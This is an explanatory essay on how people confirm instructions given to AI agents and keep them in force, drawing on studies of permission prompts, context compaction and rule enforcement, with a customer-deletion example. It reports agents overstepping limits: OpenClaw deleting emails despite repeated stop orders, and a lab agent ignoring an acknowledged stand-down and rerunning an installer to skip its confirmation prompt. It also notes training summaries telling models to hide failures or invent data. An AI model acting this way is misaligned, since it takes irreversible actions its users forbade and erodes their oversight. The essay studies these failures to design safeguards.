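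Other evidence makes inattention more plausible. Anthropic also describes a test in which paid reviewers caught only a small minority of the dangerous commands they were shown, and caught fewer as their sessions went on. And 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. They could not catch errors at the checks they skipped, though some no doubt had good reasons for skipping them.

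The 39% figure is more encouraging for using restatements. Perhaps people read a plan more carefully because it arrives less often and concerns the whole task. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, or users may reject a good plan because seeing it changed their minds. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were wrong, or how many wrong plans users accepted, so the figure shows that people reject plans but not how well they judge them.

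An automated check can take over some routine approvals, but it has a similar weakness. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an early version of the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the change's history.

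The same article describes a user who asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. Claude tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic wants the checker to block such a deletion because the request is vague and the action is irreversible. The checker can stop the agent, but the user still has to clarify which branches they meant.

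### When a confirmation is worth the interruption

If people stop paying attention when an agent asks too often, the agent needs a rule for when to ask. Let m be the chance that it has misread the task, d the chance that the check catches a misreading, L the cost of acting on one, and c the cost of interrupting the person. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is m × L. If it asks first, the expected loss is m × (1 − d) × L + c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

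m × d × L > c

In the invented example, the chance of a misreading, m, is 0.20. The restatement reveals 70% of misreadings and the manager notices 60% of those, so the chance of catching a misreading, d, is 0.42. Multiplying m by d gives 0.084, so a five-minute check saves time on average if a misreading would take more than about an hour to fix. Restoring thousands of wrongly deleted customer records could take a week, so the agent should ask the manager to confirm.

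The value of d is easy to forget. Suppose the manager has grown so used to approving things that they now miss 95% of visible misreadings. The five-minute check is then worthwhile only if a misreading would waste about twelve hours or more. It is still worthwhile for the deletion, but it prevents fewer than one misreading in every 100 tasks, compared with 8.4 before. Adding another approval button would do little for the shop. It would be better to ask less often about trivial things and to show the manager something that makes errors easier to see.

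Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn a more general version of this rule into a procedure for agents. The agent estimates how likely each possible intention is and how good each action would be under it. It then imagines the possible answers to a question and works out how much better its choice would be, on average, once it had the answer:

value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now

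The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the burden on the user, and otherwise it acts. In one test, a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess in an animal guessing game, so the same doubt justified more effort. Across four kinds of task and several levels of burden per question, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

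Dong and colleagues have the model estimate the probabilities itself, which is a weakness because agents tend to be overconfident before they start a task. An agent that puts the chance of a misreading, m, at 1% will skip a check it needs. For an irreversible action, it seems safer to base m on how often the agent has misread similar tasks, or to require confirmation regardless of the estimate.

A confirmation can also be useful when the agent has understood everything. According to *Proactive Service Agents*, a 2026 framework for deciding when an agent should act, a question has no positive information value if the answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its later actions. For example, a manager's "yes" may give the agent permission to delete something without changing its beliefs.

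How disruptive a question is depends on what else is going on. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention. An agent that looks for missing information itself leaves the person free to help with the other tasks, and an agent that asks can carry on with other work while it waits. The shop's agent could look for a written retention policy before asking what "inactive" means, then prepare the backup until the manager replies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research from 2004 and 2008 showing that people's results also depend on when they are interrupted, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed interruption.

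### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers of telephone services faced this trade-off in the 1990s, when callers could ask a computer for train times but speech recognition often made mistakes. If a caller asked for a train to Luton, the system could reply, "You want to go to Luton. Is that right?" Explicit confirmation like this gives the caller a clear chance to object, but a call becomes tedious if the system confirms the destination, date and time this way.

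With implicit confirmation, the system includes what it has understood in its next question, such as "What time do you want to travel to Luton?" A caller who wants Luton gives a time, so the confirmation adds almost no delay. If the caller said "Leeds", they have to notice the error and correct it instead of answering. If they miss the error and say "nine o'clock", the system treats Luton as confirmed.

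A common design used the speech recogniser's confidence score to choose between explicit and implicit confirmation. The system confirmed explicitly when the score was low, implicitly when it was higher, and sometimes not at all when it was very high. Implicit confirmation disrupts the user less but is also less likely to catch an error.

An agent can do the same in writing. If it writes, "I'm listing customers with no login for twelve months. Should I include staff accounts?", it is implicitly asking the manager to confirm the login definition, but a busy manager may answer only the question about staff. That is acceptable for a list, which the agent can redo in a minute. Before the deletion, the agent should ask about the definition directly, because an answer about staff accounts is poor evidence that the manager has accepted the definition.

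### How often to check a long task

A confirmation at the start can't catch mistakes the agent makes later, and a longer task gives the agent more chances to make them. The person could check every step, which might take longer than doing the work themselves, or check only at the end and risk having to redo most of the work.

*When Should Users Check?*, published in October 2025, offers a way to choose the points in between. Its authors first watched eight people supervise agents and found that most followed the same routine. They confirmed whether the result looked right, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from there. For a stretch of work between two checks, the expected time is therefore roughly:

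time to confirm + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to correct and redo the work)

Leaving more steps between confirmations reduces the number of confirmations, but makes an error more likely and means it takes longer to repair. The method works backwards from the last step to find the best next checkpoint from each position. In the study's five-step example, the agent has a 30% chance of failing at each of the first two steps and a 10% to 15% chance at each later one. Once the person has verified the first step, the fastest schedule is to check again after the second step, after the third, and at the end.

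In a test of the method, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks at the recommended points, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Each check was also quicker because it covered fewer steps. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

Nearly all the benefit came from catching early errors. Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error was near the start and about 2% when it was in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error was near the end. The agent made an error in all of these runs, so the saving would be smaller for an agent that usually gets everything right.

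This indirectly supports restating a task, because a misread instruction is the earliest error an agent can make. The paper also suggests having the agent present a structured plan before it starts, since early errors often come from a poorly communicated goal.

Their model assumes that a person who checks a wrong step will always see that it is wrong, but in their own observations people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. If people can miss errors, they may catch one in a later check that they missed earlier, and the best schedule could be different. The model also counts only time and assumes that the agent can go back and redo a step.

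The shop's agent can rerun a query but can't undo a permanent deletion, so the fastest schedule of checks may be wrong for this task. The paper proposes mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A check after the deletion would only show the manager which customers had been deleted, so the shop needs one check when the agent has restated the task and another on the saved list of customers, immediately before the deletion.

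## Keeping the confirmed instruction in force while the agent works

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The request ended with "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes a screenshot of the chat. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what the agent was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI incident database entry whose summary is AI-generated.

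The same approach had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost the instruction in the process. The screenshot can't confirm this because it shows the agent's commands but not the text the agent was working from.

The instruction was clear. If OpenClaw had restated it at the start, the restatement would probably have been correct and Yue would have approved it. But approval helps only as long as the instruction keeps affecting what the agent does.

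### How compaction loses an instruction

Everything an agent reads takes up space in its context window, including every email and every result from a tool. Compaction makes room by replacing older text with a summary. It usually works like this:

1. The software that runs the agent measures how full the context window is.
2. When the text reaches a threshold, the software asks a model, normally the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far.
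3. The software removes the older history and puts the summary in its place. Some programs also keep the latest messages word for word.
4. The agent carries on from the summary.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives 90% to 95% of the context window as the usual threshold for compaction. An agent working through a small inbox may never reach that threshold, which fits Yue's account of why the test went well.

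*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of compaction in coding agents, describes a summary as a prediction about what the session will need later. Suppose the shop's agent has spent an hour inspecting tables, and its summary reads, "Backup complete. 40,000 inactive customers selected. Next step: delete them." Each statement about the work is accurate, but the summary omits the manager's request to approve the list before the deletion, because that request is neither something the agent has done nor an obvious next step.

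Agents also differ in the information they get about their own summaries. Claude Code adds a note that the summary may be out of date and explains where to find the full transcript. An agent with this note could look up the manager's exact words, but it would first have to recognize that the summary might be missing something.

### How often constraints disappear

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the inbox task 100 times to test whether compaction could cause this kind of failure. They told an agent built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions but not to act until the user said so. After compaction, they sent it a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion.

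The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100. The summary had dropped the constraint in 28 of those 30. Overall, summaries dropped it in 75 sessions and kept it in 25, so the risk can be split into two parts:

chance of losing the constraint and acting against it = chance of losing it × chance of acting once it is lost

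0.75 × 0.37 = 0.28

The agent also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the constraint. The experiment therefore makes Yue's diagnosis plausible but can't establish what happened in Yue's inbox.

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 constraints in longer conversations with several compaction methods, which kept only 17% of the constraints on average. The results varied widely, and GPT-5.4-mini kept as many as 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another. The hardest conversations were artificial. The researchers had joined more than a hundred unrelated chats, so a model could reasonably assume that a preference from the first chat no longer applied. But retention was also low on real material, where no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written in software issue reports.

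Salle and colleagues tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on tasks that take hours. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a program and was forbidden to copy the original, use the internet, or wrap the original in new code. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build.

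This pattern is bad for the shop because "delete inactive customers" is the task and "leave open disputes alone" is a restriction on it. The quality of the work may also give the manager no warning. Compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents could reread their files to check their progress, but the rules were only in the conversation.

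The manager could have the agent save the approved restatement in a file so that at least one copy survives, but the agent would still have to reread it. When Salle and colleagues saved the entire earlier conversation to a file and told the agent where it was, the agent's scores didn't improve.

A constraint specific to one company is probably at greater risk than a general safety rule. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that compaction weakened compliance with organisations' own policies 8.3 times as much as it weakened compliance with hard safety norms. A model may avoid an obviously dangerous act without a reminder, but it can't work out from general knowledge that this shop keeps records that have open disputes.

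### What an agent does without the limit

An agent that loses a constraint doesn't always violate it, since it may be cautious anyway. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed constraints to measure how often violations follow. Five models did simulated office and technical jobs, each of which could be done in a permitted way. A program recorded whether the models took an unauthorised action that had an effect in the simulation.

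In one job, the agent had to restore a failed service. It could prepare a rollback to an earlier version but needed the release owner's approval to carry it out. The researchers gave it a summary that kept the goal and mentioned the earlier version but omitted the need for approval. The agent went ahead without approval in all 25 runs.

Across ten jobs, agents crossed the missing limit in 62% of 250 runs. They never crossed it when the researchers repeated the same jobs with the constraints in view. The rate ranged from 30% to 92% depending on the model, and it also varied by job. It was 28% for permanently deleting old records, the job closest to the shop's.

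Ying and colleagues also checked whether shortening the history was harmful in itself. Agents given a summary that included the constraints committed no violations in 100 runs, while agents given a summary that omitted them committed violations in 87% of runs. The 87% comes from four jobs on which agents had already done especially badly, so the 62% is a better general estimate. Neither figure measures how often constraints get lost in practice, because the researchers decided what each summary left out.

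Keeping the constraint in view also didn't fully prevent violations. In an earlier part of the study, with six other jobs, agents that could see the constraints still took an available unauthorised action in 28 of 300 runs (9%). Without the constraints, the rate rose to 55%. When no unauthorised action was available, the rate was necessarily zero, whatever the agent remembered. This is another reason to keep the deletion tool locked until the manager approves the list.

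### Summaries that add permissions and rules

A summary can also contain an instruction that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* looked for such additions in more than 2,000 summaries by two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Each simulated task came with an official record of what the agent was allowed to do, so the researchers could check any claim about permission against it.

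| Addition to the summary | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| A restriction that nobody had set | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| An approval that nobody had given, or that no longer applied | 0.1% | 1.3% |

These are minimum estimates, because two AI readers examined only the summaries that an automatic filter had flagged.

In one task, a person approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval. The summary included the approval but not the withdrawal. Working from that summary, the agent renamed the folder in two of four runs, and in none after the researchers replaced the false approval with neutral text. Over two sets of such cases, removing false approvals cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. The researchers decided to pool these results after seeing them, and the reduction in a later set was smaller, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

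Removing false restrictions had a less certain effect. In the test the researchers planned in advance, the agent asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and in 119 without the false sentences, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of these restrictions arose after the system rejected a request about the wrong item. Deleting the false sentence didn't give the agent the right item, so it often asked again.

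Replacing one vague sentence in the agent's standing instructions, "Some actions need approval," worked better. The researchers' new sentence said that only actions named in the rules or the user's request needed approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the agents still asked for necessary approvals about as often. The new sentence would suit a manager who has written down every limit, but it could be dangerous at the shop, where nobody has yet mentioned the disputes, because it tells the agent not to ask about anything that isn't in writing.

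Larger models can produce such summaries too. The study cites OpenAI's reports that some summaries written during training contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and has since reduced the rate. If the shop's agent compacts its history between the manager's approval and the deletion, it seems worth having the software check any approval in the summary against the manager's actual messages.

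### Forgetting a constraint and failing to apply it

An agent can also break a constraint that it still remembers, just as it can misapply an instruction that it has restated correctly and can still see. The manager needs to know whether the agent lost the instruction or failed to follow it, because restoring the instruction won't help an agent that still has it.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) uses the term "State Integrity Collapse" for the failure to apply a remembered constraint. In one example, a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product over $50. Eight turns later, it recommended headphones for $349.

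The researchers tested for this by splitting a conversation into two copies. The conversation began with a constraint and continued with requests that didn't repeat it. In one copy, they asked the model to list its active instructions. In the other, they gave it the next task. Because the copies had the same history, the answers showed what the model could recall and what it did at the same point in the conversation. Asking both questions in a single conversation would have spoiled the test, because recalling the constraint might have reminded the model to follow it.

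For each test, let r be 1 if the model recalls the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be 1 if its behaviour in the other copy passes and 0 if it fails. Over N tests:

recalled-but-broken rate = (number of tests with r = 1 and b = 0) ÷ N

The main experiment gave each of seven models 125 tests, with the constraint up to 12 turns back.

| Models | Tests | Failures | Failures where the model recalled the constraint | Share of failures | Share of all tests |
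|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 875 | 79 | 70 | 88.6% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 125 | 47 | 43 | 91.5% | 34.4% |
| The other six | 750 | 32 | 27 | 84.4% | 3.6% |

The 88.6% is a share of the failures, not the rate at which models break constraints they remember. Most models did well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed every test, and five others passed between 90.4% and 98.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 62.4% and accounted for more than half of the failures.

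In some of the 70 cases, the model may have followed the constraint but done the new task badly. An answer had to do both properly to pass. The researchers scored the two requirements separately in a smaller check of 70 answers, in which models followed the constraint 81% of the time but met both requirements only 57% of the time.

That smaller check also asked for recall every time, whereas the main experiment asked only after a failure. In three cases a model recalled a constraint and broke it, and in ten it followed a constraint it hadn't recalled. In one of those ten, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused to state its instructions. A model's answer about what it remembers is therefore imperfect evidence in both directions, and the 88.6% might change if models were asked differently.

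The type of constraint mattered too. In a further test that left out Gemini, models at turn 50 could always recall constraints involving numbers but followed them only 79.2% of the time. All five failures required the model to count something in its own answer, so the models seem to have had trouble counting while writing, not remembering the constraint. If the manager sets a limit of 50,000 deletions, a program should count them.

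The manager can use the split test by copying the session just before the deletion and asking one copy what limits apply. If its answer leaves out the disputes, the manager can restore that instruction before the other copy deletes anything. If the answer includes them, the manager still has to check the list of customers.

### An acknowledged order to stand down

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent acknowledged an instruction and acted against it six hours later. The university lab where this happened used six agents. The main one ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and could install software, while another, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work.

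The lead researcher asked both agents about a new software tool. The main agent recommended installing it immediately, the reviewing agent objected, and the researcher decided to wait. The reviewing agent then sent a message telling the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged it.

Six hours later, the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked for any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the answer to a configuration problem. The researcher replied "continué", meaning roughly "keep talking". The agent wrote "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started installing it in the same turn.

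When the installer prompted for confirmation, the agent reran it with an option that skipped the prompt. This installed 107 components and overwrote a registry, removing the entries for the lab's 17 original components. The agent then installed a package system-wide and attempted a command that needed administrator rights, which the computer blocked. The researcher noticed about twelve minutes into the conversation and told the agent to stop, which it did. The next day, the reviewing agent found the system-wide package but missed the 107 components, which were found only in a later investigation.

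It is unclear from the records whether the agent had lost the stand-down instruction or had given it too little weight. Cuadros and Maiga favour the second explanation. The agent's standing instructions were to ask first when uncertain but also to "be resourceful before asking", and the forwarded thread may have made the tool seem more urgent. The agent's own later account fits this explanation, but they rightly treat it as weak evidence of what caused the behaviour.

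Like the promises agents make at the outset, the acknowledgement gave the lab no control over what the agent did later. The stand-down was only a message and didn't remove the agent's ability to install software. The ambiguous "continué" would have been harmless if the agent's software had required separate approval for the installation tool.

### Reminders and repeated restatements

The easiest remedy is to repeat the instruction. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, restating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. That is still far too many for an irreversible action. The restated constraint could conflict with the compaction summary, which might already describe the task as deleting emails.

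Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested reminders within a single prompt. Three models had to follow a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters, while answering questions or doing sums. They followed the rule 67% to 88% of the time when it was buried in the prompt, and 90% to 100% of the time when the prompt put it under a prominent heading and ended with a reminder.

Part of this gain probably came from the models having less to do, because the version with a reminder usually left out a writing task that the version without one included. Mittal also ran a fairer comparison, which tested the same prompts with and without the final reminder, using one to five rules. The reminder raised the chance of following all the rules by an average of only 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points. In individual conditions, the effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, though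 each condition had only ten prompts.

Models most often missed rules about how to end an answer, but they reliably followed rules against using certain words or commas. Mittal suggests that a model can apply a ban with every word it writes, but has to remember a rule about the ending until it gets there. Although "Delete nothing without approval" is worded as a ban, it matters at one moment late in the task, so the shop shouldn't assume the agent will follow it as reliably as those bans.

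Zhu and Yuan compared a single reminder with a more persistent method. In the second, the software showed the model the active constraint at every turn, expressed the constraint in a form a program could check, and had the model retry up to twice if its answer failed. The table shows the percentage of tests passed at turn 12.

| Model | No remedy | One reminder | Restated every turn, with checks |
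|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0 | 97.6 | 98.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0 | 65.6 | 78.4 |

Restating the constraint every turn accounted for 62% of the recovered compliance and used about 13% more tokens. The checks and retries accounted for much of the rest. The least reliable model improved the most, but it still failed more than a fifth of the tests.

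Another option is to handle constraints separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a separate step extract them from the conversation and attach them to the summary. More than 90% of the constraints then survived, and models complied 93% to 96% of the time. In Chen's tests, copying the relevant constraint into the context unchanged reduced violations to zero and took about 47 tokens. The shop's software could simply attach the approved restatement to every summary. There is hardly any reason not to do this, though it protects only what the restatement contains.

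### Rules that software enforces

All these methods still depend on the model following the text. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared rules written in the prompt with rules enforced by a program. Its agents worked in text-based simulations, including a science lab and an online shop. In one lab task, the agent had to select the thermometer before the substance it was testing, and the wrong order could end the task at once. The researchers derived such rules from the agent's past failures, then either wrote them in the prompt or had a program block any action that broke them.

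| Simulation | Runs with a violation, no added rule | Rule in the prompt | Rule enforced by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science lab | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Online shop | 40% | 39% | 1% |

The violation figures are near zero partly because the program that blocked the violations also counted them. The agents' task scores are more informative, and they were 10.1 points higher in the lab and 8.0 points higher in the shop. In a further test, the agents did best when the program blocked the action and also told them why. An agent that sees only a refusal may try another way to get the same result, as the lab's agent did when the installer stopped it.

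Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested the steps between text and enforcement. An agent handled simulated purchasing projects in which the user cancelled some steps, changed the order of others and sometimes mentioned finished work again. It had to carry out each step once, at the right time, and repeat it only on request. With one large model that didn't reason before each turn, it completed whole projects without an error at these rates:

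| What the agent received | Projects completed without an error |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 38% |
| The conversation and an accurate checklist | 55% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, with a program refusing wrong actions | 98% |

In one project, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking the agent to repeat it. The agent wrote that the checklist marked the step as done, then repeated it anyway. An accurate record evidently doesn't ensure that the agent will act on it. When the model reasoned before each turn, instructing it to follow the rule and enforcing the rule no longer gave significantly different results, so a stronger agent may need less enforcement.

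Zhang and colleagues also found that an agent did better with a list it kept itself than with the accurate checklist supplied to it. This somewhat supports having the agent restate its progress and limits as it works, although the result reversed in another test.

### Which instructions can become rules

A program can enforce an instruction reliably if it can detect a violation from recorded facts, such as whether a backup exists or who approved an action. Zhang and colleagues turned an airline's booking policy into such rules, and a large model's success rate rose from 39% to 54%. A smaller model that rarely broke the policy did not improve. In another test, the program had to judge from ordinary text whether it was time for an action. It sometimes judged wrongly, and enforcing its decisions made the smaller model perform worse than if the model had just read the conversation.

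Zhao and colleagues' system allows six kinds of rule. A rule can require one action before another, block a repetition that changes nothing, block an action whose effect already exists, or forbid returning to a place the agent has visited. It can also replace a vague reference with the item the goal implies, or restrict an action to items relevant to the goal. Instructions that fit none of these types remain text. Some of the shop's instructions would similarly become rules, and the rest would remain text.

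| Instruction | What a program would check | Can the program enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Back up the database first" | Whether a complete backup exists | Yes |
| "Delete nothing until I approve the list" | Whether the manager approved this exact list | Yes |
| "Keep customers with open disputes" | The dispute field in each record | Yes, if the shop records every dispute there |
| "Finish before Friday" | The date and the state of the job | Only partly, because blocking actions can't make the agent start |
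| "Keep anyone who might come back" | Nothing it can look up | No |

The manager could make the last instruction enforceable by replacing it with a definition, such as "keep anyone who has opened a newsletter this year". But that would be a new decision about what the manager wants, and the definition might be a poor substitute for the original instruction.

A rule can also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested each proposed rule on records of earlier runs and rejected those that would have blocked too many useful actions. The accepted rules still had a harmful blocking rate of 6.5% on new records, compared with 23.1% for the rejected ones. The shop could test a proposed rule on last year's deletions before relying on it.

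People also change their instructions, and software that keeps repeating the old version can then mislead the agent. Zhu and Yuan tested this by having users change or cancel a constraint. Models given only the conversation wrongly followed the old constraint in 1 of 35 cases. They did so in 26 of 35 when the software kept inserting the outdated version, and in none when it inserted the updated one. So if the manager decides on Thursday to extend the cut-off from 12 months to 18, the software has to replace the saved restatement and cancel the approval of the old list.

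## Complex tasks and requirements nobody can state

Software can enforce every line of an approved restatement, but the shop's agent can still delete the customers with open disputes because no line mentions them.

### Requirements that neither side mentions

The manager can check a restatement only against what they have in mind, so how the disputes are handled depends on who thinks of them.

| Manager has the disputes in mind | Restatement mentions them | Result |
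|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The manager confirms the rule |
| Yes | No | The manager can notice the gap |
| No | Yes | The restatement reminds the manager, who can then decide |
| No | No | The manager has nothing to compare and says yes |

When neither the manager nor the agent thinks of the disputes, reading the restatement more carefully doesn't help. It matches everything the manager had in mind, so the manager can honestly answer "yes."

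The agent might still leave those customers alone without being told to. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions, and left different ones out of the prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

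The models did best on format requirements, such as starting with a summary, and guessed 70.7% of them. They guessed 22.9% of requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. "Keep customers with open disputes" is a requirement of this kind, since it concerns a small group that the request gives no reason to think about. The study used GPT-4o, o3-mini and a Llama model, and current models probably guess more. But a manager who relies on such guesses may be surprised when the model changes. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write easy-to-skim answers.

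Stating every requirement is also only a partial solution, because models follow each one less reliably when there are many. The models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time. When the prompt stated 19 together, GPT-4o met them 85.0% of the time on average and Llama 79.7%, partly because some requirements conflicted. People also state requirements that models would meet anyway. The models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' real prompts even when those requirements were left out. The manager would do better to leave out instructions about the report's layout and describe exceptions instead.

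Agents on long tasks also struggle when details are missing. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two details from each of 100 tasks that required several tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all the original tasks at least once in three attempts, but it solved only 47% of the altered ones, or 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions. The drop is larger than a typical manager would see, because the researchers chose half of the altered tasks from cases where agents had consistently failed without the missing detail.

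They also compared deleting a detail with replacing it with something vague, such as "the file". The vague version could be harder for agents because they often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas a missing detail sometimes prompted them to ask. "Inactive customers" is similarly vague. It looks complete, so the agent has little reason to notice a gap.

Unlike the manager, the simulated user had the missing details in front of it and could supply them when the agent asked the right question. A manager who hasn't thought of the disputes will answer no to "Is there anything else I should know?" Asking "Should I keep customers who are waiting for a refund?" would work, but the agent would have to think of those customers itself.

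### Knowing more than one can tell

Some requirements occur to people only when they see the work. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each do 20 web tasks with an agent and studied why they stepped in. People who had asked the agent to buy toothpaste, for example, often didn't name a brand until they saw the agent choosing the wrong one.

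They also stepped in to repeat requirements the agent had ignored, such as a $100 price limit for shoes, and to get it out of loops or past pages it couldn't operate. A restatement that named the product the agent was going to buy might have brought up the toothpaste brand, but it wouldn't have helped an agent that couldn't use a drop-down menu.

The toothpaste buyers could name the brand as soon as they thought of it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi was interested in knowledge that is harder to express. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face without being able to list the features that identify it, and they ride bicycles without knowing how they stay upright. Polanyi worked out what a cyclist does to correct a small lean:

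radius of the turn ∝ speed² ÷ angle of lean

To stay upright, a cyclist steers towards the side they are falling to, and turns more sharply the further they lean. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule, and someone who memorised it would still fall off.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Polanyi's term covers several different things. Some knowledge could be stated but isn't, because people keep it secret or don't realize that someone else needs it. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge and gives the example of scientists learning to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. Much of what they had to learn from colleagues who had already built one was of this sort. The disputes are another example, since the manager could explain the rule in one sentence but hasn't thought to.

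Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and Collins argues that, as far as we can foresee, nobody can make it explicit. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it can't judge how far a loaf may differ from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people accept as good bread. Cycling also involves this kind of knowledge. Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's book on the subject distinguishes balancing on a bicycle, which the body learns, from riding it in traffic, which depends on knowing how other road users behave.

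Suppose the manager also wants the agent to write to customers whose accounts are closing, in a way that "sounds like us". The manager can tell at a glance whether a draft does, but may be unable to say why one apology sounds warm and another false. Even a long list of rules about tone wouldn't fully capture what the manager wants.

An agent may still manage this quite well. Language models learn from human writing, and much of what they learn about tone was never written down as a rule. The agent could also be given ten old emails the manager liked. So the manager may still be able to convey a requirement that nobody can state. But a restatement can't confirm that the agent has understood it. An agent that says "I'll write in a warm, personal tone" could then write either a good email or a terrible one, so the manager has to see a draft.

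### Rules that need interpreting

Even a requirement that people can put into words may not settle every case. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding 2 and gets everything right in tests up to 1,000. Asked to go further, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies, "But I went on in the same way." The pupil naturally understands the order as "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000 and so on".

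The teacher could add another rule to explain the first, but the pupil could misunderstand that too. Wittgenstein writes that an interpretation "still hangs in the air along with what it interprets", and he makes the same point about a signpost. Nothing on it shows that people should walk toward the pointed end. A second sign could explain this, but people would need to know how to read that sign too.

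Saul Kripke turned this into a sharper puzzle in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. All their past sums fit ordinary addition, but they also fit an invented operation called quaddition:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

A sceptic asks what makes it true that a person meant addition all along, so that they should answer 125 and not 5 to 68 + 57. Past answers can't settle it. One reply is that the person was disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that people have no disposition to add numbers too big for them to handle, and that what someone would answer can differ from what they ought to answer. Other philosophers reply that meaning addition is a basic fact that needs no further fact to explain it, and the debate is still open.

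The shop has a small version of this problem. Suppose the manager and the agent agree that "inactive" means no login for twelve months. Some customers have the shop's phone app, which logs in automatically every night. The agent asks whether those logins count, and the manager replies that only logins by the customer do. That answer doesn't settle what to do about a customer whose daughter uses the account, or one who clicked a newsletter link that opened the site already logged in. The manager could keep answering questions like these for a long time.

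Wittgenstein thought instructions can still work. People follow signposts without trouble because they have learned to, in a community where everyone uses them the same way. An explanation only has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise happen, not every one that someone could imagine. An inexact instruction like "Stand roughly here" usually works well.

This is a sensible standard for a restatement. The shop needs a rule about the app if thousands of customers have it, but it can ignore the daughter. Examples also help, particularly ones that separate one reading of the task from another.

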